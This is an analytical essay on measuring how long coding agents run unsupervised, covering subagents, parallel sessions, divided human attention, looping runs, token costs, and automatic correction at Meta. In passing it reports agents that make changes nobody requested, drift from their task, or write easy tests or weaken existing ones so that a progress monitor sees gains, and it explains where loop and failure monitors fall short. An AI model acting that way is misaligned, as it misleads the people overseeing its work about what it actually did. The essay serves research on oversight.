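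Pauses that should have happened but didn't are harder to find. A good place to look is pushback. When a user corrects the agent, a reviewer could check whether the agent had guessed at something that one question would have settled. Comparing the pushback rate in turns with and without questions would be less informative, because difficult tasks tend to produce more questions and more pushback.

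Permission requests need a different test, because a request can be worth making even if people nearly always approve it. If each takes five seconds to answer, 100 requests take a little over eight minutes. At a 3 per cent rejection rate, the user would block three actions, which would justify the time if it prevented an hour of repairs, but not if all three actions were trivial. Companies would need to record what each rejected action would have done, and check a random sample of approved actions for harm that the user missed.

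Those records should also show whether the user rejected one action or the agent's whole approach, a distinction that Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to make. A user who refuses one command may be happy for the agent to reach the same result another way.

Connecting these records for individual users would also help. As *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, researchers know little about whether developers who grant agents more autonomy approve actions more carefully, or whether those who review code closely also look closely at permission requests. If people who used auto-approve also caught more errors in the finished work, their longer runs would reflect a change in how they supervised. If they caught fewer, the longer runs would more likely mean they were supervising less.

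## How to count subagents and parallel agents

The counts so far mostly treat a run as the work of a single agent. But an agent can start other agents, and a person can run several at once. An analyst then has to decide which agents' tool calls to count and whether to add overlapping minutes together.

### How agents come to run in parallel

An agent starts a subagent with a tool call that contains a written task. The harness gives the subagent a fresh context window and its own loop of model requests and tool calls. When the subagent finishes, the parent agent receives its answer as the output of the original call. If the parent starts three subagents together, they can work at the same time.

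The blog post *Stop Running One Agent at a Time* describes two other arrangements in Claude Code. In an agent team, separate copies of Claude share a task list and message each other. In a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a script that hands out many subtasks, compares the results and repeats until they agree.

Subagents can also make a longer run possible, because their work doesn't fill the parent's context window. Suppose again that the first prompt takes 20,000 tokens and each call adds 3,000. One agent making 64 calls would need 212,000 tokens, too many for a 200,000-token window. If the parent makes four calls and three subagents make 20 each, the parent needs only 32,000 tokens and each subagent 80,000.

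A person can run agents in parallel without subagents by opening several sessions. In its study of transcripts from seven staff members, METR describes one who often had ten or more terminal windows open. He kept separate working copies of the same project so he could work on several changes at once. He also wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work in advance, which sometimes let agents run for one to three hours or more while he started others.

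### Four measures of parallel work

Suppose turn B of the example session used subagents. The parent works for 2 minutes and makes 4 tool calls, 3 of which start subagents. Each subagent works for 10 minutes and makes 20 calls. The subagents run at the same time while the parent waits, so the turn lasts 12 minutes.

| Measure | Calculation | Turn B | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
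| Elapsed time | End time − start time | 12 minutes | How long did the work continue without the user? |
| Agent-hours | Sum of every agent's running time | 32 minutes, or 0.53 hours | How much agent time did the request use? |
| Peak concurrency | Largest number of agents running at any moment | 3 | How many agents ran at the busiest point? |
| Agents per person | Agent-hours / (elapsed hours × people) | 32 / 12 ≈ 2.7 | How many agents did each person have running on average? |

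These values exclude the time the parent agent spends waiting. Counting the parent as running throughout would give 42 minutes of agent time, a peak of 4 and an average of 3.5 agents per person.

There is also more than one reasonable way to count the tool calls. The parent made 4 calls, the busiest subagent made 20, and all four agents together made 64. Turn B originally had 24 calls, so a company that introduced subagents could report that its longest series of calls had fallen to 4 or risen to 64.

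The total of 64 best measures how much the agents did before the user could respond, since any of those calls might have deleted a file. The 20 calls are more useful for judging how long a single agent can keep working. The parent's 4 calls are a poor measure of either, because a parent that delegates all its work will always have a low count.

The user could also have given the whole job to one agent or opened three sessions. The table assumes that dividing the work doesn't change the total amount, apart from the parent's share.

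| Arrangement | Human messages | Longest turn | Calls in the longest turn | Agent time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent does the three parts in order | 1 | 30 minutes | 60 | 30 minutes |
| A parent starts three subagents | 1 | 12 minutes | 4 or 64 | 32 minutes |
| The user opens three sessions | 3 | 10 minutes | 20 | 30 minutes |

The user hands over the same work in each case, but the longest turn is three times as long in the first row as in the last. Anthropic measures turns in elapsed time, so its published durations would fall if people moved from the first arrangement to either of the others, even though agent-hours would hardly change.

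### OpenAI's figures for Codex

Johnston and colleagues measured agent-hours and concurrency in Codex and estimated the size of people's requests. They compared OpenAI's workers with outside users on personal plans and on business or enterprise plans. Software processed the usage records, so the researchers didn't read the messages.

They calculated each person's daily running time as follows:

1. Add up Codex's active time in each turn, which includes gaps of up to 30 minutes.
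2. Leave out turns that ran as part of a script.
3. Assign the whole turn to the person who started it and to the day it began.
4. Add all of that person's turns together, even if they overlapped.

Under the fourth rule, one person's agent turns can total more than 24 hours in a day. The results, including the median, cover only people who used Codex that day.

On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI worker ran 2.5 hours of agent turns. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours on an average day in the recent period, up nearly 88 per cent since 7 April, which implies about 38 hours at the start. Lower percentiles grew faster in proportion but added fewer hours. The rise was broader than the late 2025 increase in Claude Code's turn durations, which was confined to the longest turns. However, a daily total can grow because people start more turns, even if no turn gets longer.

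Outside OpenAI, running time at the 99th percentile grew by about 25 per cent for organisational users and 50 per cent for individuals. Johnston and colleagues describe the company as an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on how much AI its staff can use. Outside customers with a monthly allowance have a reason to avoid running several agents at once for long periods.

To measure concurrency, the study counted turns in different threads (separate Codex conversations) that overlapped for more than 30 seconds, and took each person's peak over a week. Only 10.7 per cent of OpenAI users never had more than one turn running at a time, while 28.6 per cent reached five or more. Among outside users, 67.4 per cent of those on organisational plans and 63.9 per cent of individuals had no overlapping turns, and most of the rest peaked at two.

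A weekly peak shows whether someone ever ran agents together, but not how often. A worker who once had five turns overlapping for a minute falls in the same group as one who had five running all week. The median of 2.5 hours, spread over an eight-hour working day, is an average of about 0.3 agents at a time, which suggests that the typical OpenAI worker was much closer to the first case.

### Why 71 hours doesn't mean a long run

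The total of 71 hours is easily mistaken for evidence of extremely long unsupervised runs. A person could reach it in very different ways.

| Pattern of work | Turns | Longest turn | Average running at once | Human messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three agents running all day | 3 | Just under 24 hours | 3 | 3 in the day |
| Half-hour turns over a 12-hour day | 142 | 30 minutes | 6 | One every 5 minutes |
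| Five-minute turns over a 12-hour day | About 850 | 5 minutes | 6 | One every 51 seconds |

Hardly anyone could keep up the last pattern by hand. The middle one seems possible for a heavy user, though exhausting, and none of its runs lasts longer than half an hour. OpenAI's summary describes the work as "distributed across multiple, parallel agents", which fits all three patterns.

Two of the rules for calculating running time add to the uncertainty. The study assigns a whole turn to the day it began, so a single 71-hour turn would also produce a 71-hour day. Shorter gaps count as active time, so three agents that spent most of the day waiting could add up to 72 agent-hours. Information on how long the individual turns lasted is missing.

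A count of agents running at one moment has the same limitation. An example is Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents running at once in August, which also appears in The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If that number is steady, it equals the rate at which agents start multiplied by how long they run on average:

agents running = starts per hour × average hours per run

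Anthropic would have 30,000 agents running at once if it started 30,000 an hour and each ran for an hour, if it started 360,000 an hour and each ran for five minutes, or if it started 1,250 an hour and each ran for a day.

If the billion or so agent decisions that Anthropic analysed in August all came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made roughly 45 decisions an hour. That is less than one a minute, compared with two tool calls a minute for a subagent in the reworked turn B. A decision may not be the same as a tool call, but the low rate suggests that many of the 30,000 agents were waiting for other programs at any moment.

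### How many people use parallel agents

Claude Code users seem to run agents in parallel about as rarely as OpenAI's outside users do. Jellyfish's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* uses 30 days of telemetry to count how many sessions each person had active at the same time. The peak was one or two sessions for 84 per cent of users, three for 11.4 per cent and four or more for 4.7 per cent. Multiple sessions were active together in 6.1 per cent of more than 7 million active minutes. Jellyfish couldn't detect subagents, so it would count the reworked turn B as one agent.

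METR's study separates parallel main agents from subagents. Its heaviest user averaged 2.32 main agents while at least one was active, or 2.74 including subagents. He had ten or more windows open, so most of them were idle at any given time. The other six people averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents, and at most 1.57 with subagents. Most of the parallel work therefore came from people opening several sessions, not from subagents. The heaviest user's averages may be too high, because he sometimes had a program feed an agent the same instructions repeatedly, and METR warns that such an agent can keep running without doing real work.

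Subagents look more common in figures that count every user or session with at least one use. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code gave at least one task to a subagent in 48 per cent of sessions. The share of turns with a subagent is probably much lower, because with about 13 prompts per session, a 5 per cent chance on each prompt would produce a figure close to that.

Whether subagents' calls are counted affects how to interpret the rise in SWE-chat from 5.6 tool calls per prompt in April to 8.7 in September. If only the September count included these calls, they would have to make up 36 per cent of it to explain the whole rise. If 5 per cent of turns used subagents, those turns would need an average of about 60 subagent calls each, as many as in the reworked turn B. That average is possible but high, so a change in counting could explain some of the increase but probably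 not all of it.

Cursor reports that 81 per cent of power users use subagents, against 15 per cent of the median band. Part of this gap arises because Cursor groups people by how many tokens they use, and subagents use tokens. Someone who starts relying on subagents is therefore more likely to be counted as a power user, even if they ask for the same work as before.

Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption* reports a similar gap for parallel sessions in Cursor. Over four weeks, 86.6 per cent of the most engaged users opened a new chat while another agent was running, and 40.4 per cent did so with at least two running. Among users between the 50th and 90th percentiles, the shares were 25.2 and 3.1 per cent. People who open more chats have more chances to do this by accident, but the share who did so with at least two agents running was thirteen times as high among the most engaged users,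 so they probably do work differently.

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) shows how subagents add to the work behind each prompt in one project, a 108,000-line program built with Claude Code over 70 days of part-time work. The project's log contains 2,801 human prompts, 1,197 agent invocations and 16,522 "agent turns", or about six agent turns per prompt. An agent turn is a step such as exploring files, calling a tool or consulting a specialist agent, so it is much smaller than a turn between two human messages. Some early log files were lost, and the records of agents calling other agents cover only 31 days.

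Vasilopoulos wrote 19 specialist agents and a table of rules for when the main agent should use them. For example, the main agent was supposed to consult the networking specialist when the networking code changed. The most frequently used specialist, a code reviewer, was invoked 154 times. When a user's rule makes one agent check another's work, the run contains more agents and calls, but the main agent has no more freedom to decide what to do. The extra calls may even make the result safer.

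### Dividing one person's attention

A person watching four agents for an hour can give each an average of at most 15 minutes of attention. Someone running 71 agent-hours in a day could give each agent-hour only about 8.5 minutes, even with ten hours of constant supervision. The median OpenAI worker, with 2.5 agent-hours, could in principle watch all of them.

How many agents one person can keep busy depends on how long each works between messages. Suppose an agent runs for r minutes, and the person then needs s minutes to check the result and write the next request. While one agent runs, the person has time to deal with r / s others, so the limit is about

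1 + r / s

The limit is 1.75 agents with a 45-second turn and one minute of human work, and 7 agents with a 30-minute turn and five minutes of human work. Since the median Claude Code turn lasts less than a minute, it isn't surprising that most people peak at one or two agents. Longer turns would make it easier to run more agents, even if people became no better at dividing their attention.

The formula assumes that switching between tasks takes no time or effort, which practitioners dispute. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani describes the strain of keeping several problems in mind while worrying about what any of the agents might be getting wrong. He quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who said that running four agents in parallel left him worn out by 11 in the morning. These are personal accounts, but they suggest that the number of agents a person can manage is lower than the formula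 predicts and falls as the day goes on.

In Jellyfish's data, even people who reached four or more sessions spent over 80 per cent of their active time with only one running. Jellyfish offers limited attention as one possible explanation. In its later report on the first half of 2026, it goes further, saying that these people were "attending to a single agent", but the telemetry shows which sessions were active, not which one the user was looking at.

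Chance could produce much of the pattern. Suppose someone has four sessions open and each is active 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Of the time when at least one session is running, exactly one would be running for 85 per cent and two for 14 per cent. Jellyfish's figure for two is 13.8 per cent. For four or more sessions, this model predicts about 0.03 per cent but Jellyfish found 3.9 per cent, so some people must have run groups of agents together on purpose. But the large share of time with one agent could mean that most open sessions are quiet for most of the day, because the user is busy elsewhere or there is nothing more to do.

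Parallel sessions can also make each agent look more autonomous. A user who sends a message every five minutes to a single session never leaves the agent unsupervised for longer than that. If the user keeps the same pace but rotates between four sessions, each agent runs unsupervised for 20 minutes between messages.

Jellyfish measures autonomy from stretches of this kind within a single session, and a pause in the agent's activity doesn't end a stretch. The median user who peaked at four or more sessions had an autonomy score of 47.5 per cent, compared with zero for the median single-session user. Some of that difference may come from users rotating between sessions. The multi-session group also used the product more, with a median of 32.5 active hours over the 30 days, compared with 0.7 for single-session users.

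None of these sources measures attention directly. METR comes closest, by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed a message. In its detailed analysis of its heaviest user, METR splits each window's ten minutes equally between the sessions he typed in. In one session, he sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. METR's model estimated that the task would have taken a person 785 minutes, 196 times the roughly four minutes of human time assigned to the session. This method assumes that he divided his attention equally between sessions, and it misses any window in which he read an agent's output without typing.

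If Anthropic's 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they would log about 5 million agent-hours a week. According to Mint, roughly 50 cases a week reach a person. That would be one case for every 100,000 agent-hours. This ratio covers only the central monitoring system, since engineers also look at their own agents' work.

To measure divided attention, a company could record how long each agent's output was open on the user's screen, with the user's consent, and how long a finished agent waited for a reply. Time on screen would not be enough by itself, because a person can leave a window open without reading it. The company could also hide a known error in some agents' work and compare how often the same people caught it when running one agent and when running four.

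## When a long run is a sign of failure

Someone running several agents at once may not notice when one gets stuck. A stuck agent can keep making tool calls for as long as its harness allows, and every call adds to its run length.

### How a stuck agent keeps going

The simplest case is an agent that repeats an action that can't succeed. Suppose it misspells the name of a package it's trying to install, mistakes the error for a network problem, and tries again. Nothing in the basic loop limits how many times it can retry.

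An agent can also switch back and forth between two fixes. For example, changing a date format might make one test pass and another fail, and changing it back reverses the results. Each edit is a sensible response to the latest test result, and no two calls in a row are identical.

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose a server is down, and a parent agent assigns a download from it to three subagents in turn. Each subagent runs a script three times, and the script tries the download three times per run. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts. At 20 seconds each, they add nine minutes to the parent agent's run, but the log of tool calls shows only nine runs of the script.

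When an agent waits for a program that has crashed, the run gets longer without any more calls, and start and end times alone can't distinguish this from waiting for a slow build. Drift from the task is even harder to detect because all the agent's calls may succeed. For example, an agent that should be fixing a login error may start tidying unrelated code.

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a run by RepairAgent, a research agent that used the older model GPT-3.5. The agent had a correct fix for a bug by its sixth iteration, where an iteration is one round of reasoning, action and result. But while trying to refine the fix, it submitted an empty one, then concluded that its earlier fixes hadn't worked, and it continued until iteration 38. The 32 extra iterations made the run more than six times as long as necessary. At RepairAgent's average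 of about 6,500 tokens per iteration, they would have used about 200,000 tokens.

### Why cost grows faster than length

Because the model rereads the whole history on every call, later calls cost more than earlier ones. If the first call reads 20,000 tokens and the history grows by 1,000 with each call, then n calls read a total of

20,000n + 1,000 × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens. That is 6.95 million for 100 calls and 23.9 million for 200, so twice as many calls read 3.4 times as many tokens. If the agent finished its useful work at call 100 and then looped for another hundred, the loop would account for 71 per cent of the total. This assumes a context window large enough for the last call, which reads 219,000 tokens. With compaction, the history would stop growing at some point, and the cost of a very long run would rise roughly in line with the number of calls.

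Most providers also offer caching. They store the result of processing text the model has already read, and charge much less when the same text comes up again. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

| | 100 calls | 200 calls | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total tokens read | 6.95 million | 23.9 million | 3.4 |
| Tokens read for the first time | 119,000 | 219,000 | 1.8 |
| Cost with caching, in full-price tokens | 0.80 million | 2.59 million | 3.2 |

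Caching cuts the cost of both runs by almost 90 per cent, but the longer run still costs more than three times as much. The table leaves out the cost of the text the model writes and any extra charge for storing the history. Caches expire, in some cases after five minutes, so if an agent waits ten minutes for a dead process, the provider may process the entire history again at full price.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt 500 bug-fixing tasks four times each. In a cost breakdown for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached history was the largest cost, even though cached tokens are the cheapest kind. The most expensive of a model's four runs on the same task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files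 much more often in the expensive runs.

Rewording the request doesn't seem to remove this variation. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a 1.34-fold spread in token use when the same task description was rerun, and none of the descriptions it tested widened or narrowed that spread. Some of the difference between long and short runs is therefore due to chance.

### Whether failed runs are longer

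Bouzenia and Pradel compared successful and failed runs of three agents, with 40 runs for each. RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 iterations and its successful ones 22. But RepairAgent had a cap of 40 iterations, so its failed runs evidently continued until the harness stopped them. A higher cap would probably have widened the gap.

OpenHands, a general coding agent, also had longer failures, some of which reached its cap of 100. AutoCodeRover's runs averaged six iterations, and its failures were about as long as its successes. It stops once it has applied a fix and doesn't test it, whereas the other two run tests and try again. The length of a failed run therefore depends partly on whether the agent is designed to detect failure.

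Other studies also found that failed runs were longer. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), they were between 12.6 and 82.5 per cent longer than successful ones, depending on the agent. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which covers bugs that need edits in several separate places, failed repairs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones. *ReCast* (2026) reports that failed runs averaged 25.9 steps and successful ones 17.2, across 2,540 runs.

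These averages combine easy and hard tasks, which can be misleading. Suppose a thorough agent and a hasty one each attempt three tasks.

| Task | Thorough agent | Hasty agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 30 steps, succeeds | 20 steps, succeeds |
| Medium | 50 steps, succeeds | 40 steps, fails |
| Hard | 70 steps, fails | 60 steps, fails |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones, because hard tasks take more steps and the agent is more likely to fail them. But on the medium task, where one agent succeeds and the other fails, the failed run is shorter.

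Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found this pattern in 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14 to 112 per cent. However, when they compared agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 63 per cent of these tasks. They therefore advise against using length alone to detect failure.

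Better agents may take more steps because they check their work, but they may also succeed for other reasons, so taking more steps wouldn't necessarily make an agent succeed more often. Bai and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing repeated runs by the same agent on the same task. Accuracy rose slightly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the one that used the second fewest, then levelled off. They ranked the runs by tokens rather than steps, but it seems that extra work mostly stopped helping after a small amount.

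Models also seem bad at stopping when they can't solve a task. Bai and colleagues compared 100 tasks that every model failed with 230 that every model solved. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the failed tasks than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. The failed tasks were presumably harder, which would explain some of the increase, but not the large difference between the two models.

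Run length can be a poor guide to how well an agent is working. On the same bug, using the same harness, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and GPT-4 took 36. Claude explored the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 found the right file but then made repeated edits, producing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests. Across the 19 agents, those that read more code before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (correlation 0.68). Those that spent a larger share of their steps on checking also tended to do better, though one agent solved 78 per cent of tasks with almost no checking.

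*Failure as a Process* (2026) notes that most research of this kind uses benchmark bugs. Benchmark runs have no user to stop them when they get stuck, as people sometimes do in everyday use. Users interrupt 5 to 9 per cent of Claude Code turns, and Anthropic attributed 17 per cent of interruptions to Claude being slow, hanging or excessive, so users would stop roughly 0.9 to 1.5 per cent of turns for these reasons.

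That is a small share of all turns, but it is around ten times the size of the longest 0.1%. If only one in fifty of these interruptions came after 45 minutes, those late interruptions would make up between a sixth and a third of the longest turns. Most people probably step in much sooner, and some of the interrupted runs were slow but not stuck. Still, failed runs could be a noticeable part of the tail that Anthropic used as evidence of growing autonomy.

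### Automatic correction at Meta

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents go wrong in ordinary work at Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent inside VS Code. The researchers read hundreds of runs that users had marked with a "Dislike" and sorted the problems into categories. They then used a language model to look for the same problems in about 43,000 runs from a five-week period.

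| Problem | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| The agent did not follow instructions | 16.0% |
| Tool calls kept failing | 14.0% |
| The agent made changes nobody had requested | 6.6% |
| The agent got stuck in a loop | 5.2% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

The researchers required at least 80 per cent of the runs the model flagged to be real cases, so up to one in five may have been false alarms. Signs of a loop included three or more similar tool calls in a row and repeated edits to the same file.

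A newer or stronger model doesn't necessarily loop less. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in loops in 3.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.2 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, even though it failed to follow instructions less often (13.2 per cent against 18.7). Developers may have given Opus harder tasks, which could explain some of the extra loops.

Wink, the correction system, uses a second model to review the run at regular intervals while the agent continues working. If the agent keeps rereading an unchanged file, for example, the second model can generate a message directing it to use the copy already in its history. The harness adds this message to the agent's conversation, but the user doesn't see it.

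After a single correction, the agent recovered in 91 per cent of cases, according to a language model that judged the next 15 steps. To count as recovered, the agent had to make clear progress without the problem coming back, but it didn't have to finish the task. Some agents recovered before the correction arrived. A separate test is a better measure of the system's effect because it included runs that the reviewer checked but did not correct. The reviewer found a problem in 18.6 per cent of checks in runs without corrections and 15.1 per cent in runs with them, a drop of just under a fifth.

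Nanda and colleagues also ran a live A/B test for 15 days, with Wink switched on for half of the traffic.

| Average per session | Change with Wink | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Engineer interventions | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Agent execution time | −4.3% | 0.073 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if Wink had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, so the reductions in tokens and interventions are reasonably well established, but the reduction in execution time isn't.

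If the figures are all accurate, execution time fell to 0.957 of its previous level and interventions fell to 0.958, so the average execution time per intervention was practically unchanged (0.957 / 0.958 = 0.999). The agent needed less help and wasted fewer tokens, but a team that tracked only run length would have seen no improvement. If execution time didn't really fall, time per intervention rose by about 4 per cent, which a team could easily miss among the other things that affect run length.

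This is one company's test of its own system, and the published results don't include the quality of the finished code, so engineers may have missed more errors. Nanda and colleagues also mention that a correction can lead the agent to stop and ask the user for input. That shortens the run, and it may well be right when the agent has drifted from its instructions.

### Cost per committed line

Another way to detect wasted effort is to divide a session's cost by the amount of work it produced. Baumann and colleagues did this for the SWE-chat collection, measuring work in lines of committed code.

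| Who wrote the committed code | Median cost per 100 lines | Median time per 100 lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent wrote over 99% | $2.71 | 10.7 minutes |
| The agent and the human both wrote some | $0.92 | 5.5 minutes |
| The human wrote all of it | $1.33 | 7.6 minutes |

Baumann and colleagues take this as a sign that the push towards full autonomy may be counterproductive. I think the comparison is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because the cost covers only the agent's tokens, while the lines include those the human wrote. Even code written entirely by humans has a cost, since the agent may have answered questions or looked for a bug. If the agent wrote about 34% of the lines in the joint sessions, its cost per line of its own code would be 0.92 / 0.34, or about $2.71, the same as when it wrote nearly everything. The times have a similar problem, because they leave out coding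 the human did before or after the session.

Lines of code also vary greatly in value. An agent that copies a long template will look efficient, while one that takes an hour to find a one-line fix for a serious bug will look very inefficient.

The biggest drawback of using cost per line to detect runaway runs is that it can't be calculated for a session with no committed code. The average would leave out an agent that loops all night and produces nothing. Baumann and colleagues could link cost to specific lines in only 47.7 per cent of sessions, and their collection already misses abandoned work. Dividing the total cost of all sessions by the total number of committed lines would include this waste, as long as the company kept records of failed sessions.

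### Telling progress from looping

A company could look for several signs of trouble during or after a run, but none of them is reliable alone.

| Signal | What suggests a loop | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated identical calls | The same call keeps returning the same result | Checking on a slow build looks the same, and alternating between two fixes looks different |
| Error rate | A large share of calls keeps failing | Rereading an unchanged file causes no errors, while good debugging often starts with a failing test |
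| Changes that survive | The agent keeps replacing its own edits | The final result is known only later, and some useful tasks change no files |
| Tests newly passed | Many calls go by and no more tests pass | The agent can write easy tests or weaken existing ones, and some tasks have no tests |

Agents tend to repeat themselves more in runs that fail. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 11.3 per cent of actions repeated the one before, compared with 5.3 per cent in its successful runs. For OpenHands the figures were 1.3 and 0.5 per cent. OpenHands repeated itself less when it failed than RepairAgent did when it succeeded, so a company using repetition as an alarm would need a different threshold for each agent.

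Code can survive because it is good or because nobody checked it carefully. In SWE-chat, 65 per cent of agent-produced lines survived when the agent wrote almost all the committed code, compared with 56 per cent in joint sessions. But an automated security scan found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in code from the sessions with more delegation, which makes it plausible that users were accepting more code without checking it carefully.

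Passing tests can be misleading too. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that needed only small fixes but that no agent solved. The best agents wrote fixes that passed their own tests but failed the benchmark's. In most cases the agent had treated a symptom rather than the underlying cause. A monitor that counted the agent's own tests would have recorded steady progress even though the fix was wrong.

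Combining the signals would help. For example, a harness could count the calls since the agent last learned something new, made a lasting change or got another test to pass. Suppose the agent ended turn B, with its 24 tool calls, without finishing the task. If the last new test passed at call 22, the agent was probably still making progress when it stopped, but if it passed at call 3, the agent may have made no progress in the last 21 calls.

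The harness would also need to give the agent time to read before it edits. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, one of the strongest agents, running Claude Opus 4.5, made its first edit after about nine steps on average. A monitor that stopped any run without a code change in the first five calls would have ended many of that agent's successful runs.
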